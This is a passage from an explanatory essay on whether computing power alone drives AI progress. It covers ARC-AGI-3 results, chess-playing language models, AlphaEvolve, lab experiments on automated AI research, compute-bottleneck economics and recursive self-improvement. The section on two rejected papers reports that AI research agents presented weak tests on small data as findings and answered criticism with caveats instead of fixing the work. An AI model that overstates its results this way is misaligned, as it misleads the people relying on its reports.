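The two main Astra scores come from the same network, so its training explains none of the 37-point difference. More computation during the test doesn't explain it either, since the adapter used less. On games that both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens, because the model no longer had to work out again what it had already understood. This is an algorithmic gain in the strict sense of a better result with less computing power, and it needed no knowledge of the games.

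The adapter did not make a weak model strong, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three times Sol's 7.8% is still far below what Astra scored with the Standard harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of the adapter with that of the new model. On the same harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. That improvement came from some mixture of computing power, text and training methods that the test cannot separate.

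### Language models at chess

Chess offers a different check, because a general model has no special program for it. In 2023 hobbyists found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at a rating of roughly 1750 when they gave it a game as a list of moves and asked for the next one. No one had designed it for chess, but its knowledge of the game did not come from general reasoning either. OpenAI researchers mentioned that year that GPT-4's training text included records of chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher.

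Newer models with better general abilities were often worse at chess. In August 2025 the data-science site Kaggle, which Google owns, held a tournament for eight general models without access to chess engines. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800, the level of casual players. One model lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves.

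The searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier language model, and the chess engine ice4 is far smaller still, yet both of these specialized programs play much better. A language model uses far more computation per move than either of them, but it writes out its analysis in words, so it examines only a few dozen positions, while an engine examines millions.

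These ratings are weak evidence about intelligence, because an able adult who has hardly played chess is also rated about 1000. Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, whereas the 2025 tournament showed that a program can write software and explain physics while playing chess like a beginner. Large amounts of computing power gave the general models some skill at nearly everything in the text they were trained on, but playing chess well still required practice or search.

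The 2025 ratings also don't show how well current models play. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it learns unfamiliar games quickly. A model that can write and run programs can build a chess engine and let it choose the moves, which would make the model's chess superhuman without improving its own judgment of a position.

### Whether scale is enough

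People who expect scaling to suffice can point to the loss curves, which have held over many orders of magnitude, and to GPT-4.5, which matched the curve's prediction. Their best argument, though, is that discovering new methods also depends on computing power. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* maintains that if computing had never become cheaper, researchers would not have made most of the algorithmic advances, however clever they were, because they could not have afforded the trial and error. The results of Gundlach and colleagues support this. If the transformer's advantage is modest with little computing power and enormous with a lot, researchers with little may overlook such a method. This applies the argument of "The Bitter Lesson" to discovery, and it supports the claim that computing power sets the pace of progress more than the claim that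 it is sufficient.

Three well-known researchers argue that human-level AI still needs new ideas. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long held that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, because a system also needs a model of how the physical world behaves. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, counting a million nerve fibers per eye as Moravec did, or about 50 times the text used to train the largest models of the time. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eye sends is repetitive and people who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else.

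Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training examples and that developers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. The ring attack on KataGo is the kind of failure he has in mind, and Stockfish, with a learned evaluation inside a hand-written search, is the kind of hybrid he recommends. Astra is harder to fit into his account because it seems to have acquired through training some of what he expected engineers to build in, at least for small games with exact rules. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

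Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that he expected artificial general intelligence to take about another decade, partly because models do not keep learning after training ends. The Provider Adapter shows that ordinary software can partly make up for this, since preserving the model's reasoning added 37 points. But this helps only within a single task and does not change the network.

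Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples, and thinks that developers have mainly widened and improved the data. The recent scores do not rule this out. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of twenty. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on roughly 50,000 times as many. AlphaZero played only about 400 times as many games of chess as a devoted player.

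Faster machines alone would not remove this difference. If the amount of text is fixed, extra computing power can only enlarge the model, and the term *B* / *D*^β in the scaling formula stays the same. Researchers test this each year in the BabyLM challenge, where entrants train models on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child encounters. Their models have learned a good deal of grammar, but none has come close to the general ability of a model trained on trillions of words.

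## AI systems as researchers: whether computing power can produce new algorithms

In every case so far, people devised the algorithm, even when the program then gained its knowledge through computation, as AlphaZero did through self-play. But a computer can also write, run and test an algorithm. If programs on faster machines can find better algorithms, then computing power can supply the knowledge of how to program a machine, which McCarthy considered the missing part. Anyone who thinks computing power is sufficient could then say that the faster machine will run a program it finds by searching.

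### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program's code and other software keeps the versions that score best (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). Its best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers.

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications by the usual method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For more than fifty years nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could also be applied to larger matrices block by block. AlphaEvolve found one with 48, which works for complex numbers. The reduction grows with the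 size of the matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs six rounds of division into 4 × 4 blocks, so the new method takes 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, or about 12% fewer.

AlphaEvolve did not look for the 48 multiplications directly. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it looked for a program that was good at finding such methods. The search ran as follows:

1. People wrote a description of the problem, a bare starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
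2. AlphaEvolve chose some of the best programs so far and showed them to a language model, which proposed changes.
3. The evaluator ran each new program on matrices of several sizes, from several random starting points. It recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it reached them.
4. AlphaEvolve added the high-scoring programs to its collection and returned to step 2.

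DeepMind's published example shows 15 successive changes, including new starting values and a new measure of error for the program to reduce. People can check the result without trusting these changes, by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine into the 16 entries of the answer.

The division of work resembles AlphaGo's, in which a network proposed moves and a search tested them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why it helps. Calling a language model takes far more computation than testing one candidate solution, so they had the model write search programs. Each program could then test millions of candidates in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds.

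The researchers also measured the effect of extra computing power. On one problem with a quick evaluator, 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than two did, but used more model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, so running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the record, at a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. In these experiments, more search could make up for a weaker model on the easier problem but not on the harder one.

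DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from large ones. Using more computing power for training reduced the amount of search needed, as in Jones's experiments with Hex. But the training text also included many programs and mathematical papers written by people, so the proposals draw on human knowledge as well as computation.

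### How large the gains were, and what people supplied

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a test on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and sped up one routine used in training Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%.

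The Gemini result bears most directly on the question, because the language models inside AlphaEvolve are Gemini models. The gain is small, since if better hardware halves training time every two years, it saves 1% in about eleven days. The two percentages also imply that the routine took only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the total time can't fall below the time taken by the parts that haven't been sped up.

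Google DeepMind has since claimed larger gains. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also reports that the payment company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google sells access to the system, and the report gives too little detail for outsiders to test these claims.

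Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to study how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow as the matrices become very large. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that computes an upper bound on that growth rate in about five hours on one graphics chip. A separate step then recalculated the bound in exact fractions, so that rounding errors could not create a false improvement.

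AlphaEvolve's evaluator, like the rules of chess for AlphaZero, determines which attempt is better without human judgment. People have to write the evaluator, and the time this takes depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of the system's users, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not known how to state and revising the score to reflect them. Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve works best when small changes to an attempt produce small changes in its score, and that it sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

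The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, although the comparison did not use equal budgets.

### What the laboratories measure

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

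Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it should not be taken as the speedup of a real training run. Expert engineers had already worked for years on the code behind Gemini, which AlphaEvolve improved by 1%. The test does allow comparisons of models with each other and with people on a task with a fixed score.

Another, less structured Anthropic experiment tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents, programs that plan and carry out work on their own, closed 97% in a total of 800 hours. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, which is less than a researcher costs. But people had chosen the problem and written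 the scoring rule, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Picking moments when people went wrong makes the models look better than they are, but the score on that sample still rose from 51% for the best model of November 2025 to 64% for Mythos Preview.

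In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The same month OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. The website Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

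A chart from OpenAI's report, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI at the company rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. This shows that researchers find the agents worth using, at least when their employer pays, but spending doesn't measure the results of their research.

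These gains have not clearly changed the overall speed of progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that speed with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026.

### Two rejected papers

All of these successes came on tasks with a score or a clear specification, and much research has neither. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

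The agents did all the engineering without help, but both human reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial data, and presented these weak tests as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

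Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model calls, although the instructions encouraged them to use them. More computing power of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the agents could not make good use of what they had. Similarly, the Go programs of the 1990s gained little from faster computers because they evaluated positions poorly. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on different agent software, produced nearly all the same failures.

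Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because ordinary peer review is a worse test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many machine-written papers and publicize only the ones that reviewers accept. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

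Anthropic argues, in response to such results, that AI advances mostly through routine work. In its account, big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, work that agents already do well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate, however, that the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text supplied 88% of the doublings in efficiency since the LSTM. If they are right, agents that automate only the routine work would speed up the smaller part of progress, at least in the pre-training of language models. Better training text also brought large gains, and filtering text is easier to automate.

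### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If agents became as good as human researchers, a laboratory could run thousands of them, but they would have to share the computing power that AI research needs for experiments. Economists ask to what extent more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Better researchers might design smaller tests and choose them well, or every idea might eventually need a test at full scale.

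The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. If labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will increase its computing power per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two inputs replace each other fairly easily and economists call them substitutes. When it is below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

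research effort = (γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is human or automated research labor, and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

For example, suppose γ is one half, *K* and *L* both start at 1, and labor grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, and research effort rises from 1 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98, so a hundred times as many researchers get less than twice as much done. The table gives other cases.

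| Growth in research labor | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If the inputs are complements, research effort never exceeds 2, however many agents the laboratory runs. Progress could then speed up without limit only if each advance made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have produced runaway growth by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

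They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories responded by buying so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. With this value, a hundredfold increase in labor in the example above would raise research effort about 35-fold.

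Whitfill and Wu also counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to grow with the largest models. On this measure, the cost of an experiment rose faster than pay, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as companies do when they cannot do without something. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

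The same data therefore support both answers, and the data are poor. The laboratories do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

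Gundlach and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that small tests can identify better algorithms. Using models thousands of times cheaper than commercial ones, they found that the transformer had an advantage over the LSTM that grew with scale. But they already knew which method had won. In 2017, a laboratory limited to tests of that size would have had to guess that an eightfold advantage would become a much larger one.

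Human labor could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October 2026, gives a formula for the most that research capacity can grow if AI does a share α of research tasks with unlimited computing power and people do the rest:

greatest capacity = human labor / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well one research task can replace another. Without AI, capacity equals human labor. If σ is 0.5, unlimited computing power multiplies capacity by at most 4 when AI does half of the tasks, by 100 when it does 90%, and by 10,000 when it does 99%. If σ is 0, meaning tasks cannot replace each other at all, the limits are 2, 10 and 100, as in Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, and judging which question is worth asking may be among them. Anthropic has already met a bottleneck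 of this kind, since Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

### Whether the improvement would feed itself

Better algorithms make better models, and better models can help find better algorithms. The economist Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organization METR, and eight colleagues worked out how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the strengths of its three links:

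- **From research effort to algorithms.** The efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into research have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.
- **From algorithms to capability.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.
- **From capability back to research effort.** Nobody has measured this link directly, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

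Claude models gained about 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by about 4. If that whole increase came with those 16 points, each point raised output by about 9%. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency would then raise research effort by only 47%, and efficiency by the same amount, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before. For each round to match the last, the 16 points would have had to multiply research output roughly tenfold.

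Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and they consider the fourfold estimate too high. But their conclusion depends on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. Epoch's guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Other evidence supports their conclusion. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI multiplied their output by between 1.4 and 2, which comes to 4% a point at most. OpenAI also reported that agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold. If so, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold rises.

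In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The benefit of each point has probably been rising, because early language models contributed almost nothing to research. An average over 16 points may therefore understate the value of the latest ones.

The loop could also speed up progress only on problems that a computer can score, such as making training code faster. AlphaEvolve's successes and the rejected papers fit this possibility. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than general ability, although advances in either could lead to advances in the other.

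All these calculations assume that a better algorithm helps equally at any amount of computing power, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training computation. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless *T* also rises. In that case, automated researchers could design algorithms that would bring no benefit until more powerful hardware existed, and hardware would again limit progress.

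Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have favored algorithms suited to large scale because they always expected more computing power soon, and so had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount. If computing power grew more slowly, people and agents would have more reason to look for such methods, and the past record would be a poor guide to how many they might find.
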